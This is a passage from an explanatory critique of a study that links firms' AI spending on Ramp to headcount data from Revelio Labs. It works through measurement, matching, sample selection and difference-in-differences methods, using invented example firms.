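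The size of the bias is unknown, but the paper contains some evidence that brief errors did not cause the main result. If Revelio Labs had undercounted many high-intensity adopters for a single month, those firms' headcount would have appeared to jump as soon as they adopted AI. Kharazian and colleagues estimate that the adopters' headcount was only 0.3 percent higher than the comparison firms' in the adoption month and 2 percent higher three months later. An undercount that faded over a year or more would be harder to rule out because it would look like gradual growth.

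Both this problem and the built-in advantage of small firms are inferences from the published formulas, and nobody has shown that either one distorted the results. The simplest test for the effect of undercounts would be to calculate intensity with headcounts from another source, such as payroll records, while still measuring growth with Revelio Labs' figures. The two sources would be unlikely to contain the same errors for the same firms in the same month. If high-intensity adopters still grew by about 10 percent, undercounts would explain little of that growth.

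Another option is to divide by Revelio Labs' headcount for the firm from six months before adoption. This is easier, but a firm that grew quickly in those six months would have a small denominator and therefore a high intensity. The economists would then be sorting firms partly by how fast they were already growing.

### High intensity then and now

The spending that put a firm in the high group looks modest by late 2026. In October 2026, as Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports, the median firm paying for AI spent almost half as much per employee as the study's high-intensity adopters had averaged when they started:

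| Firms | AI spending per employee per month |
|---|---|
| Low-intensity adopters, first three months (average) | $2.78 |
| High-intensity adopters, first three months (average) | $33.67 |
| All paying firms, October 2026 (median) | $16.32 |
| Top 10 percent of paying firms, October 2026 (median) | $801 |
| Top 1 percent of paying firms, October 2026 (median) | $10,200 |

Averages and medians are not directly comparable, and the October figures include firms that have been buying AI for years, while the study's figures cover only each firm's first three months. Still, the top tenth of firms now spend about 24 times what the high-intensity adopters averaged. Spending is rising quickly. In mid-2026 Ramp put the median at $11.38, which it compared to the price of one seat on an enterprise chatbot plan. At that price, the low-intensity adopters' spending would have bought roughly one seat for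 every four employees.

A survey of executives found a much higher average. US firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025, or about $113 a month, according to *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. This average includes hardware, training and IT support as well as software, and it gives more weight to firms with more employees. A few heavy spenders also raise it. More than half of the firms expected to spend no more than $200 per employee in 2026, or less than $17 a month.

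The amount of AI a dollar buys also changes over time. Kharazian reports that the average price of tokens fell 21 percent in one month in the autumn of 2026. The study ranks all adopters on one dollar scale, whether they started in 2023 or 2025, so a later adopter could get much more use out of AI at the same intensity score. Late adopters do not seem to dominate the high-intensity group, as they would if firms had begun with bigger budgets as AI improved. The panel follows high-intensity adopters for an average of 13.4 months after adoption and low-intensity adopters for 14.7, so the two groups started only about a month apart on average.

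## Counting a firm's workers from online profiles

Kharazian and colleagues used headcounts that Revelio Labs estimates from public online profiles, mostly on LinkedIn. Revelio counts the people who say they work at a firm, then adjusts for those who have no profile or have not updated it.

### From profiles to a monthly count

Revelio Labs copies the profiles from the web and revisits each one only occasionally. *Time Travel on Professional Profiles* (Bloom, Moore and colleagues, 2026), which Simon also co-wrote, found a median gap of 58 days between copies.

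Next, Revelio Labs removes fake and duplicate profiles. Its *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025), which describes how the company produces its national job statistics, lists the warning signs of a fake. They include an unusual number of connections for someone of that seniority, very frequent job changes and digits in a name. To find duplicates, the company groups profiles that share details such as name, education and work history, scores how similar they are, and merges those above a set score.

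Revelio Labs then standardizes what people wrote in their profiles. It gives "BofA" and "Bank of America" the same company identifier, and by default it counts a subsidiary's staff toward the parent company. Job titles are harder to standardize because the same title can mean different jobs. According to Revelio Labs' *Methodologies*, its software also uses a person's skills, job description, earlier jobs and connections. It may classify someone titled only "manager" as a technical manager if that person used to develop software and has many technical contacts.

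The start and end dates on the profiles give the monthly counts. Revelio Labs' *FAQs* give the formula:

headcount(t) = headcount(t−1) + joiners(t) − leavers(t−1)

Someone who leaves in March still counts in March and drops out in April.

Online profiles cover about two thirds of employed Americans, and office workers are more likely to have one than manual workers. Revelio Labs therefore weights each profile by one divided by the chance that a person in that job and place has a profile. In its examples, an engineer with a 90 percent chance counts as 1.1 people, and a nurse with a 25 percent chance counts as 4. It estimates these chances by comparing the number of profiles in each occupation with government employment totals.

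Firm D, an invented company that makes software for home-care agencies, has 14 visible profiles. The chances for engineers and nurses come from Revelio Labs' examples, and the other two are made up:

| Job | Profiles | Chance of having a profile | Weight | Weighted headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineers | 6 | 90% | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Sales representatives | 4 | 80% | 1.25 | 5.0 |
| Customer-service agents | 2 | 50% | 2 | 4.0 |
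| Nurses | 2 | 25% | 4 | 8.0 |
| Total | 14 | | | 23.6 |

The last step corrects for job changes that people have not posted yet. If Revelio Labs' model predicts 0.9 unposted joiners and 1.5 unposted leavers, Firm D's headcount becomes 23.0.

The weights are averages for an occupation, and a small firm may be far from average. If Firm D's two nurses are the only ones it employs, the estimate is six nurses too high. The weights also make the estimated headcount volatile. It falls by 4, or 17 percent, when one nurse leaves, compared with 1.1, or about 5 percent, when one engineer leaves.

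For its national statistics, Revelio Labs adds further weights by metropolitan area and industry and applies a multiplier to each company. Kharazian and colleagues say their headcounts are weighted but do not specify which of these adjustments the headcounts include.

### The groups of workers in the paper

Revelio Labs places every job on a seven-level seniority scale, and the economists use it to define three groups besides total headcount:

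| Level | Example titles | Group in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Entry | Paralegal, software engineer trainee | Entry-level |
| 2. Junior | Accounts receivable bookkeeper, legal adviser | Entry-level |
| 3. Associate | Attorney, senior tax accountant | Non-entry |
| 4. Manager | Account manager, lead lawyer | Non-entry and manager-plus |
| 5. Director | Head of legal, VP of network engineering | Non-entry and manager-plus |
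| 6. Executive | Managing director, law-firm partner | Non-entry and manager-plus |
| 7. Senior executive | CEO, CFO | Non-entry and manager-plus |

They also count workers in eight job categories: engineering, sales, marketing, administration, finance, science, operations and customer service. They separately count entry-level engineers and people with bachelor's degrees, MBAs, law degrees and PhDs. The job categories may change in a later study. A Revelio Labs page now lists ten broad job groups, while an older copy of the page lists seven.

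The economists measure each group by its share of the firm's total headcount, which shows whether the mix of staff has changed, and by the logarithm of its size, so that changes read roughly as percentages. A firm may have no one in a group, and zero has no logarithm, so for every group except total headcount they add one before taking the logarithm. This understates growth in small groups. If a firm goes from two entry-level workers to three, the group grows by 50 percent, but the measure gives 33 percent. High-intensity adopters averaged only 9.9 entry-level workers before adoption.

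### Who counts as entry-level

Revelio Labs determines a person's seniority level by averaging three scores, one based on their current title, company and industry, one on their job history, and one on their age. It then converts the average into one of the seven levels by comparing it with typical scores for words like "junior" and "director".

Age and work history can move a junior worker out of the entry-level group. A 45-year-old former teacher who starts as a trainee programmer scores low for the job but higher for age and experience, and could be placed at level 3. Age is often an estimate too. Bloom and colleagues had to infer it from people's education, and could not do so for 39 percent of the US profiles they studied.

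Titles cause other errors. "Account manager" is a typical level 4 title, but some firms give it to graduates in their first sales job. A newly qualified attorney is likely to be at level 3, while a bookkeeper with twenty years' experience may be at level 2. Entry-level headcount therefore measures the number of junior jobs, which is only loosely related to the number of young people a firm employs. It may also include interns, because Revelio Labs names the lowest level "Entry level / Intern" and the paper does not mention removing them.

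Bloom and colleagues also found that 19.7 percent of established US LinkedIn users had changed the title or description of a job after leaving it, as had nearly a third of those in technology and information. Someone who left a firm in 2023 as a "junior support agent" might later change that title to "support lead". In a newer copy of the data, the firm would then have fewer entry-level workers in 2023, and its entry-level growth since then would look larger. The errors cancel out if former staff of adopters and of comparison firms make such edits equally often. Bloom and colleagues did not measure how often an edit changes a person's seniority level, so the size of this problem is unknown.

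### Headcount and hiring

Headcount rises when more people join a firm than leave it. Entry-level headcount also depends on promotions, because a worker who moves from level 2 to level 3 leaves the group without leaving the firm. In this invented example, every firm starts the year with 100 entry-level workers:

| Firm | Hires | Departures | Promotions out of entry level | Entry-level workers at year end |
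|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison firm | 40 | 25 | 15 | 100 |
| Hires more people | 52 | 25 | 15 | 112 |
| Loses fewer people | 40 | 13 | 15 | 112 |
| Promotes fewer people | 40 | 25 | 3 | 112 |
| Hires, loses and promotes fewer | 30 | 8 | 10 | 112 |

The last four firms all end the year with 12 percent more entry-level workers than the comparison firm, but only one of them hired more. The last of the four hired a quarter fewer.

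Revelio Labs' data could separate these cases because they include each firm's joiners and leavers as well as its headcount, according to *Understanding the Revelio Labs Datasets*, a University of Toronto library guide. Kharazian and colleagues list only headcounts and shares of headcount as outcomes, but they write that AI adoption "is associated with hiring growth". Ramp's title for Kharazian's letter and the headlines in HCAMag and Big Technology were also about hiring.

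More hiring probably explains at least part of the rise. Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS)* (2026) put US attrition, the share of workers who leave their employer in a year, at 20.7 percent in October 2026 and the hiring rate at 20.9 percent, so total employment hardly changed. A firm with those rates would have to halve its departures to grow by 10 percent in a year without hiring more people. That would be a large drop, but it is possible in a weak job market, when people hold on to their jobs.

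Headcount and hiring can move in opposite directions. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, used Revelio Labs' data to study 5,414 large firms, many of which bought the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. In a simple before-and-after comparison, buyers' technical hiring was 5.1 percent lower after the purchase, but their technical headcount was 1.8 percent higher. The buyers had hired heavily in 2021 and then slowed down, so their workforces were still growing while their hiring fell.

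Raymond and Dillon then used a better comparison, based on contract reviews that firms had scheduled with GitHub before Copilot went on sale to businesses. Firms that adopted Copilot because of a review cut their technical hiring by 29 percent after a year, from about 55 hires a quarter to 39, with no detectable change in technical headcount or departures. The drop is small for firms that average more than 8,000 employees, so Raymond and Dillon would have missed it if they had looked only at headcount. The average high-intensity adopter in the Ramp study is about 300 times smaller and may behave differently.

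### Comparisons with official statistics

Revelio Labs uses the same kind of profile data to publish monthly national estimates, the Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS). Economists can check these against figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the government agency that surveys employers.

The usual test compares estimates of how many jobs the economy gains or loses each month. The Revelio Labs methodology document gives the correlation between its estimates and the BLS employer survey as 0.74 in one place and 0.80 in another (1 would mean that the two always moved in step). The BLS surveys of employers and households have a correlation of only 0.31 with each other.

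An outside check came out slightly lower. The Richmond Fed's *Monthly Job Reports*, by an economist at one of the US central bank's regional branches, compared private estimates with the BLS figures for 2022 to 2025:

| Monthly change in jobs, compared with the BLS | Revelio Labs | ADP |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.691 | 0.798 |
| Months with the right direction | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| Months within 50 percent of the BLS figure | 45.8% | 64.6% |
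| Months within 25 percent | 22.9% | 45.8% |
| Months within 10 percent | 4.2% | 16.7% |

Getting the direction right was fairly easy, because the economy gained jobs in most of those months. Estimating the size of the change was much harder, and Revelio Labs came within 10 percent in only two of 48 months. The private sources can also contradict each other. For September 2025, RPLS showed a gain of 60,000 jobs and ADP a loss of 32,000, according to the Richmond Fed's *Public and Private Labor Market Data*. Estimating monthly job changes is a demanding test, though, since 60,000 jobs is less than 0.04 percent of US employment.

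Revelio Labs' hiring and departure rates match the BLS figures less closely and are consistently lower. Hiring fell by about 30 percent in both sources from January 2022, but the BLS series mostly leveled off in mid-2024 while Revelio Labs' kept falling through 2025. Part of the gap comes from seasonal and short-term jobs, which people often leave off their profiles. Revelio Labs also misses some "silent exits", when people stop working to retire, care for family or look for another job but don't update their profiles, so they can stay in their old employer's headcount.

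Kharazian and colleagues cite weaker evidence than this. They write that Revelio Labs' weighted figures closely track benchmark statistics, but the only benchmark they name is RPLS, which Revelio Labs itself produces from professional profiles. Even a match with BLS figures is partly due to the weights, which Revelio Labs sets using BLS data. Monthly changes are a fairer test because the weights don't force them to agree with the BLS's.

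### What a national match shows about a 27-person firm

The 1,664 high-intensity adopters had an average of 26.7 employees each, or about 44,000 in total, which is 0.03 percent of the US workforce. If Revelio Labs overstated each firm's headcount by 10 percent, the national total would be too high by about 4,400 jobs, an error too small to notice.

At a single small firm, chance alone produces large errors. If each of 27 employees has a two-in-three chance of having a profile, Revelio Labs would see 18 of them on average and weight each by 1.5. But at about three in ten such firms, it would see fewer than 16 or more than 20, and its headcount estimate would be below 24 or above 30. These errors largely cancel out in an average over many firms.

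Errors linked to AI adoption would not cancel out. Suppose two people without profiles leave a 27-person firm, and it replaces them with two people it found on LinkedIn. The number of employees Revelio Labs can see rises from 18 to 20, and its estimate of the firm's size rises from 27 to 30. The firm appears to have grown by 11 percent, though its headcount hasn't changed. If high-intensity adopters recruit this way more than later adopters do, some of their measured growth is not real. Nobody has tested for this, and agreement with national totals cannot rule it out.

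The national statistics (RPLS) also leave out some of the least reliable cases, namely interns, freelancers and companies with fewer than five visible profiles. Kharazian and colleagues require a *weighted* headcount of at least five, so a firm with only two visible nurses would pass with a weighted headcount of eight.

The best available firm-level check on Revelio Labs' headcounts comes from Raymond and Dillon. About a fifth of the firms they study report headcounts in the annual filings that public companies make to US regulators. The correlation between the filings and Revelio Labs' figures was 0.756 for headcount and 0.576 for its year-to-year change. The second correlation matters more for a study of growth, and it implies that the filings account for only about a third of the variation in Revelio Labs' growth figures. Some of the mismatch arises because Revelio Labs counts contractors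 and the filings usually do not. But Revelio Labs uses such filings to calibrate its estimates, so the two sources are not fully independent. Small private firms don't file these reports, so checking their headcounts would require payroll records.

### Late updates and the end of the panel

The economists ended the panel in February 2026 to limit errors from late profile updates. Revelio Labs notes that people are slow to update their profiles after changing jobs, especially if they were laid off. The change then appears in the data only after Revelio Labs copies the profile again. Someone who loses a job in February and updates their profile in May might not show up as a departure until July.

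When people switch jobs and update their profiles late, their old employer looks too big and their new one too small. When people lose their jobs and have no new one, a late update only makes the old employer look too big. Suppose everyone at a 27-person firm has a profile, each profile counts as one worker, and the firm lays off three people. If two of them still list the firm as their employer, it appears to have 26 employees when it has 24.

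Revelio Labs' lag model is meant to correct this. It compares old copies of the data with newer ones to estimate how many moves were missing at first, then uses that to predict how many are missing now. This works as long as people update their profiles about as slowly as they used to. If finding a new job now takes longer, laid-off workers may keep their old job on their profiles for longer, and the model would remove too few of them. The model also accounts for known layoffs, but layoffs at small firms are hard to track because federal law generally requires public notice of mass layoffs only from employers with at least 100 workers.

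Late profile updates would bias the study's main estimate if adopters had more unrecorded departures than the later adopters they are compared with. This would happen if AI led firms to cut jobs, so the error would tend to hide those cuts.

The study's design partly protects against late profile updates. The latest possible adoption month is December 2025, so from then on there are no later adopters to compare with. Under the published rules, the main estimate should therefore use no headcounts after November 2025, which gave profiles up to seven months to catch up before the paper appeared. The economists could measure the remaining error by repeating the analysis with a newer copy of Revelio Labs' data. If the newer copy revises adopters' 2025 headcounts down by more than those of later adopters, late updates inflated the original result.

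## Matching the two sets of records and choosing the firms

Kharazian and colleagues joined each firm's spending to its headcount by web domain, the name a company uses for its website and usually its email. They accepted only exact matches, so they did not join records whose domains differed by even one letter.

For the Ramp data, Kharazian and colleagues took domains from three sources: customer records, alias domains (extra domains belonging to the same business) and the "account-resolution layer". They don't explain the last source, but it is presumably the software that works out which accounts belong to the same customer. Revelio Labs' *Datasets* describes a reference file that gives a website for each company, along with its largest subsidiary and ultimate parent.

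Revelio Labs normally matches clients' company lists more loosely than by exact domain. It weighs identifiers such as name, stock ticker and website, scores each possible pair from 0 to 1, and picks the highest. Matching on exact domains is better at distinguishing unrelated firms with the same name, such as two called Summit Consulting. But it misses businesses that have no website or use free email accounts, so the sample probably underrepresents the smallest and least technical firms.

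### Three examples

Firm A, the invented company with 50 employees, has one domain, which appears once in Ramp's records and once in Revelio's. The two records can therefore be matched, and the firm's AI purchases and headcount go into the same rows of the panel.

Firm E has 30 employees and recently changed its name and domain. Ramp has the new domain, but Revelio Labs still has the old one. The match fails unless Ramp also lists the old domain as an alias. The match could also go wrong if Revelio Labs treats the two names as two companies, with 12 people under the new name and 18 under the old one. The economists can keep only one of the two companies, so Firm E would appear to have 12 or 18 employees. As staff updated their profiles, the "new" company would seem to grow quickly and the "old" one to shrink.

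Firm F is a design studio with 40 employees that uses the domain of its parent, a manufacturer with 1,000. Revelio Labs lists both companies under that domain. The economists break such ties by comparing standardized names and by firm size. If the Ramp account is in the studio's name, the name comparison should favor the studio. They don't say how much weight each test gets, or whether the size test favors the larger company. If the studio spends $1,200 a month on AI, its AI intensity is $30 per employee with the right match and $1.20 with its parent's headcount.

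Finally, the economists match each Ramp business to at most one Revelio company, and each Revelio company to at most one Ramp business. Otherwise, if the studio and the manufacturer both had Ramp accounts, both accounts could match the manufacturer's Revelio record, and the panel would include the same 1,000 workers twice. But if a company has two Ramp accounts that Ramp hasn't already combined, the panel may omit the spending in one of them.

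### Where a firm begins and ends

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Provides Resources, Data Tools, Website for Small Businesses* (2026) defines an establishment as a single physical location and a firm as one or more establishments under the same owner. In the linked sample, a "firm" is a Ramp business paired with a Revelio company, and the two may not cover the same part of an organization.

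Acquisitions can widen the gap. By default, Revelio Labs counts an acquired company's staff in the parent's headcount even for the years before the purchase. Amazon bought Whole Foods in 2017, for example, but Revelio Labs includes Whole Foods' workers in Amazon's headcount from 2008.

The company does this to avoid an artificial jump when one firm buys another, which is useful in a study of growth. If a firm with 60 employees buys one with 40, it should not appear to have hired 40 people. But the method can separate the unit that buys AI from the unit whose workers Revelio Labs counts. In this invented case, the larger firm adopts AI in 2024 and makes the purchase in 2025:

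| | Buyer alone | Buyer with the acquired firm |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount before adoption | 60 | 100 |
| Monthly AI spending | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| AI intensity | $30 | $18 |
| Headcount a year later, before the purchase | 66 | 106 |
| Growth | 10 percent | 6 percent |

The buyer appears to have used AI less and grown more slowly than it actually did. If the acquired company had its own Ramp account and domain, its 40 workers could also appear under its own name.

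Revelio Labs gives every subsidiary its own ID and can separate subsidiaries from their parents on request. Kharazian and colleagues don't say whether their headcounts separate the two. The choice probably matters more for low-intensity adopters, which are larger, than for high-intensity adopters, which averaged 27 employees and are unlikely to own many other companies.

### Five rules for staying in the sample

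After matching, the economists applied five rules:

| Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|
| At least $5,000 of total Ramp spending a month for six months in a row | Keep firms that use Ramp regularly |
| At least $5,000 of Ramp spending in each month used | Leave out months when a firm barely used Ramp |
| Weighted headcount of at least five in each month used | Leave out firms where one person's move would change headcount enormously |
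| Adoption at least three months after the firm qualifies under the first rule | Observe the firm before it adopted AI |
| Spending observed for the first three months of adoption | Calculate AI intensity |

Kharazian and colleagues explain the purpose of only the last two rules, and the purposes given here for the others are inferences. Stevens gave reasons for similar limits in his earlier freelance study. He required $2,500 of spending in at least two consecutive months of 2021 to exclude firms that joined Ramp or built up their spending later. He also dropped firms that spent less than $2,500 in the final quarter so that closures would not affect his results.

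Under the first rule a firm qualifies in its sixth month of regular spending and then stays qualified. The earliest adoption month that the fourth rule allows is therefore the ninth month of regular spending. Here is how four invented firms fare:

| | Architecture firm | Software startup | Caterer | Marketing agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spends $5,000 a month from | March 2023 | January 2024 | Never for more than five months in a row | January 2023 |
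| Qualifies | August 2023 | June 2024 | Never | June 2023 |
| Earliest adoption month allowed | November 2023 | September 2024 | None | September 2023 |
| Adoption month | February 2024 | January 2024 | May 2024 | April 2024 |
| Headcount before adoption | 30 | 12 | 15 | 9 |
| Result | Kept | Dropped | Dropped | Kept until headcount falls below five |

The architecture firm passes every test. The startup was already paying for AI when it joined Ramp, so the economists cannot see what it was like before it adopted AI. The caterer is large enough and uses AI, but its business is seasonal and its spending dips too often.

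After adopting AI, the marketing agency shrinks from nine employees to seven in December 2024, and to four in March 2025. The economists use its records through February 2025, which show a fall of 22 percent. They drop its records from March onward, so the estimate leaves out the full fall of 56 percent.

The fifth rule adds little to the definition of adoption because it matters only for firms that started buying AI in January or February 2026, at the end of the panel. The economists would have classed these firms as never-adopters if they looked only at spending within the panel, but the rule would have removed them if the economists also used Ramp's later records to date adoption.

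### No count of the losses

Kharazian and colleagues report the final total of 21,559 firms, but not the match rate or the number of firms that each rule removed. Matching and the selection rules probably removed many firms, judging by Ramp's customer counts. Ramp has described its data as covering more than 50,000 businesses and now bases its AI Index on more than 85,000. Neither number is the right denominator for a match rate, because some of those customers joined after the panel ended or too late to qualify.

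Why firms were dropped matters as much as how many were. If most were too new to Ramp, the sample has too few recent customers. If most had no matching domain, it probably has too few businesses with little online presence, whose workers Revelio Labs also finds hardest to count. Anyone repeating the study should report how many firms remain after the match and after each rule, by size and sector. They should also check a random sample of the matches by hand, because Kharazian and colleagues report no error rate for them.

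### What the rules do to the results

The fourth rule removes new customers that were already paying for AI when they joined Ramp, but it does not remove long-standing customers that look like new adopters because they moved existing AI contracts onto Ramp.

The same rule also removes many of the earliest adopters. The economists leave out of both the adopter and never-adopter groups any firm that met the adoption definition before its ninth month of regular Ramp spending. This probably excludes many companies that were founded after ChatGPT's release and bought AI from their first months. The exclusion removes some firms that buy AI to resell, but as a result the 10.2 percent estimate provides little evidence about companies built around AI from the start.

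A firm that barely passes has three usable months before adoption. The economists check for differences over the 12 months before adoption, so the earliest months of that check include fewer firms.

The minimums for spending and headcount hide some job losses, as they did at the marketing agency. A firm that closes drops out of the sample instead of counting as a firm with no employees. This matters most for high-intensity adopters because they are small, and a firm with seven employees is much closer to the cutoff than one with 200. If adopting AI made small firms more likely to fail, an estimate based on the survivors would miss that effect.

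Later adopters must also survive, since a firm that closes before buying AI never becomes a later adopter. This makes the two groups more alike, but it limits the result to firms that stayed in business, kept using Ramp and had at least five employees. The economists could test how much this matters by reporting what share of adopters and of later adopters were still in the sample after 12 and 24 months. A higher dropout rate among adopters would be a warning sign.

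### The three groups

About 26 percent of the firms in the linked sample adopted AI. Kharazian and colleagues describe adopters as they were in the month before adoption and never-adopters as they were in December 2024:

| | Never-adopters | Low-intensity adopters | High-intensity adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average headcount | 103.9 | 193.4 | 26.7 |
| Median headcount growth over the previous year | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
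| Average salary | $93,847 | $103,916 | $125,683 |
| Share in tech-adjacent sectors | 25.9% | 50.2% | 63.8% |

The average headcounts make never-adopters look bigger than most of them are. Their median is 26.8 employees, compared with 46.8 for all adopters. A typical never-adopter is about as big as the average high-intensity adopter, but it paid its workers less and was growing much more slowly. The difference in growth existed before the adopters bought AI, so the economists do not use never-adopters for their main comparison.

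The salaries are also estimates. Revelio Labs predicts them from a person's role, seniority, company and country, using a model trained on job postings and labor certification applications, with a typical error of 14 percent. The gap of nearly $32,000 between high-intensity adopters and never-adopters is much larger than this error, but it partly reflects the kinds of jobs these firms have. The "tech-adjacent" label is also broad, covering finance and insurance, all professional, scientific and technical services, and the information sector, which includes software and media.

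High-intensity adopters started with a smaller share of junior workers than the other groups. Dividing the average number of entry-level workers by average headcount gives 37 percent for high-intensity adopters, 52 percent for low-intensity adopters and 63 percent for never-adopters.

Adopters were also much more likely to have venture capital backing, with 34.0 percent receiving it compared with 9.5 percent of never-adopters. The gap was smaller for private equity, at 9.4 and 6.0 percent. The paper does not split these figures by AI intensity, but other Ramp data suggest that venture-backed firms spend far more on AI. According to TechInformed, Ramp found that they spent a median of $76 per employee per month, compared with $7 at firms backed by private equity.

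Kharazian goes further in his letter, writing that who funds a firm predicts its AI adoption better than its sector does. The published shares imply that about 56 percent of the venture-backed firms in the sample adopted AI, compared with 21 percent of the others. But adoption differs just as much between sectors, and many venture-backed firms are software companies. The paper doesn't compare venture-backed and other firms within each sector, which the economists would need to do to show whether funding or sector predicts adoption better.

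### Adoption by sector, size and engineering share

The information sector had the highest adoption rate in December 2025, at 53.7 percent, and arts and entertainment had the lowest, at 11.3 percent. Ramp's AI Index gives much higher rates but puts the sectors in the same order:

| Sector | Linked sample, December 2025 | Ramp AI Index, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 53.7% | 79.9% |
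| Finance and insurance | 43.6% | 73.7% |
| Manufacturing | 22.8% | 60.9% |
| Retail | 21.7% | 49.9% |
| Construction | 15.1% | 43.2% |
| Health care | 14.3% | 42.5% |
| Accommodation and food | 11.5% | 33.0% |

The Ramp index is nine months more recent, defines adoption more loosely, and does not remove firms for adopting too soon after they join. The matching sector order suggests that these differences did not change which sectors look most interested in AI.

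Adoption also rises with firm size and with the share of engineers, but the paper's text and its chart disagree on some of the percentages:

| Firms | Adoption rate in the text | Adoption rate in the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 employees | 12% | 14.3% |
| 250 to 999 employees | 41–43% (all firms above 250) | 41.5% |
| 1,000 or more employees | 41–43% (all firms above 250) | 40.0% |
| No engineers | 9% | 11.8% |
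| Engineers are 30–50 percent of staff | 36% | 38.5% |

In both versions, large firms are much more likely to adopt than very small ones, and adoption peaks where engineers make up 30 to 50 percent of staff. In the chart, adoption falls to 32.9 percent at firms where most staff are engineers. Kharazian and colleagues guess that mixed workforces have enough technical skill to set up AI tools and enough other work to try them on.

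The text may describe an earlier version of the sample. Kharazian's newsletter includes an image labeled "Updated figure" next to its passage on small firms, with no explanation of what changed. In December 2026 Ramp still listed the paper as last updated in June. The mismatches are only a few points and don't directly affect the headcount estimates, but anyone quoting these rates should say which version they come from.

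### How the sample differs from US business

The US had 5.58 million firms with between 1 and 499 employees in 2023, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. The linked sample, which also includes some larger firms, equals less than half a percent of that number. These firms chose to use Ramp, so they may not represent US business as well as a random sample of the same size could.

Ramp acknowledges that most US firms are smaller than its typical customer. It has also conceded, as "a fair criticism", that its customers may be more likely to adopt AI because they already use an AI-oriented spending platform. Ramp replied that the data may still understate adoption because they leave out free tools and personal accounts. That is a reasonable defense of an adoption rate, but not of the jobs estimate, because Ramp's customers may hire differently from other firms even if the data miss some AI users.

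Ramp also notes that its customers come from many industries, the largest groups being professional services, health care, software, manufacturing, construction and finance. The firms behind the main result are less varied, since nearly two thirds of high-intensity adopters are in the three tech-adjacent sectors. The study's rules narrow the sample further, because a firm that spends less than $60,000 a year through Ramp can qualify only if it concentrates its spending in half the year.

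Researchers can correct part of this by weighting, for example by giving restaurants more weight until they count for as much in the sample as they do in the US economy. Ramp invites researchers to do this with its AI Index, but Kharazian and colleagues report no such weights for their headcount estimates. Weighting by size and sector would correct only the mix of firms. A 30-person construction firm that pays its bills through Ramp may be better run, better funded or growing faster than one that does not, and the weights would not account for those differences.

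## Comparing adopters with firms that adopted later

After the matching, the economists had to estimate how many people each adopter would have employed without AI. That estimate depends heavily on which firms they compared the adopter with.

The 15,926 never-adopters are a poor comparison group because adopters were already growing faster before they adopted AI. If the median high-intensity adopter and the median never-adopter had kept growing at their earlier rates, the adopter would have been about 15 percent further ahead after two years even if AI had no effect. Kharazian and colleagues plotted the average headcounts of adopters and never-adopters, and the two lines separated well before adoption.

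They therefore compared adopters with firms that adopted later, using only months before the later adopters started buying AI. The choice makes a large difference for low-intensity adopters, which seem to gain 6.5 percent compared with never-adopters but nothing compared with later adopters.

### An example with two firms

Economists call this kind of comparison difference-in-differences. It takes the change at one firm and subtracts the change at another over the same months. Suppose Firm G adopts AI in January 2024 and Firm H adopts it in January 2025:

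| | Firm G | Firm H |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption month | January 2024 | January 2025 |
| Headcount in December 2023 | 40 | 50 |
| Headcount in December 2024 | 48 | 55 |
| Growth | 20 percent | 10 percent |

If Firm G had grown at Firm H's rate, it would have had 44 employees in December 2024. It had 48, so the estimated effect of AI is 9.1 percent more employees. Firm H's larger size in both months doesn't affect the estimate because the method compares only growth.

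The economists use the logarithm of headcount. Firm G's log headcount rose by 0.182 and Firm H's by 0.095. The difference of 0.087 log points converts to the same 9.1 percent.

Comparing Firm G with a never-adopter that grew from 50 employees to 51 would produce a very different estimate. At that firm's growth rate, Firm G would have reached only 40.8 employees, and the estimated effect would be 17.6 percent.

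### Firms that adopt at different times

Firm H is a usable comparison only until it adopts AI in January 2025. The traditional method fits a single regression to all firms and months, with one adjustment for each firm and one for each month, so it still partly compares new adopters with firms that already have AI.

Using an earlier adopter as the benchmark can reverse the sign of the result. Suppose Firms G and H would not have grown without AI, and that AI raises a firm's headcount by 5 percent in its first year of use and by another 10 percent in its second. In 2025, Firm H is in its first year and grows 5 percent, while Firm G is in its second and grows 10 percent. With Firm G as the benchmark, AI seems to have cut Firm H's headcount by about 5 percent, although it created jobs at both firms.

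The economists Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna published a method in 2021 that avoids this. It makes a separate estimate for each cohort, meaning all the firms that adopted in the same month, in each calendar month. It then averages the estimates. Kharazian and colleagues define the effect for one cohort in one month as:

ATTₖ(g, t) = E[ Yᵢₜ(g) − Yᵢₜ(0) | Gᵢ = g, i ∈ k ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
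|---|---|
| i | A firm |
| t | The calendar month of the estimate |
| g | The month in which the cohort adopted AI |
| k | The intensity group, low or high |
| Gᵢ | Firm i's adoption month |
| Yᵢₜ(g) | Firm i's log headcount in month t if it first adopts in month g |
| Yᵢₜ(0) | Firm i's log headcount in month t if it still has not adopted by then |
| E | The average over the firms described after the vertical bar, which are those in group k that adopted in month g |
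| ATT | "Average treatment effect on the treated", the effect on firms that did adopt |

The economists can observe Yᵢₜ(g) for an adopter, but never Yᵢₜ(0), because the firm did adopt. They estimate it from later adopters. Leaving aside an adjustment for sector, the calculation is:

estimate = (average change in log headcount from month g − 1 to month t at firms that adopted in month g) − (average change over the same months at firms in the same intensity group that adopted after month t)

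If Firms G and H were the only firms in their intensity group, the estimate for g = January 2024 and t = December 2024 would be 0.087 log points, as in the example.

The economists then line up the cohorts by event month, the number of months since adoption. A firm's adoption month is event month 0, so December 2024 is event month 11 for Firm G. They report results for event months −12 to 24, and their main estimate averages months 0 to 24. In the standard version of this average, every adopting firm counts equally in each month it contributes. Months soon after adoption have the most influence because more firms reach them.

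### The same intensity group and the same sector

The economists run the whole procedure separately for the high-intensity and low-intensity groups. This avoids comparing a 25-person software startup with a 200-person manufacturer that buys a few chatbot seats.

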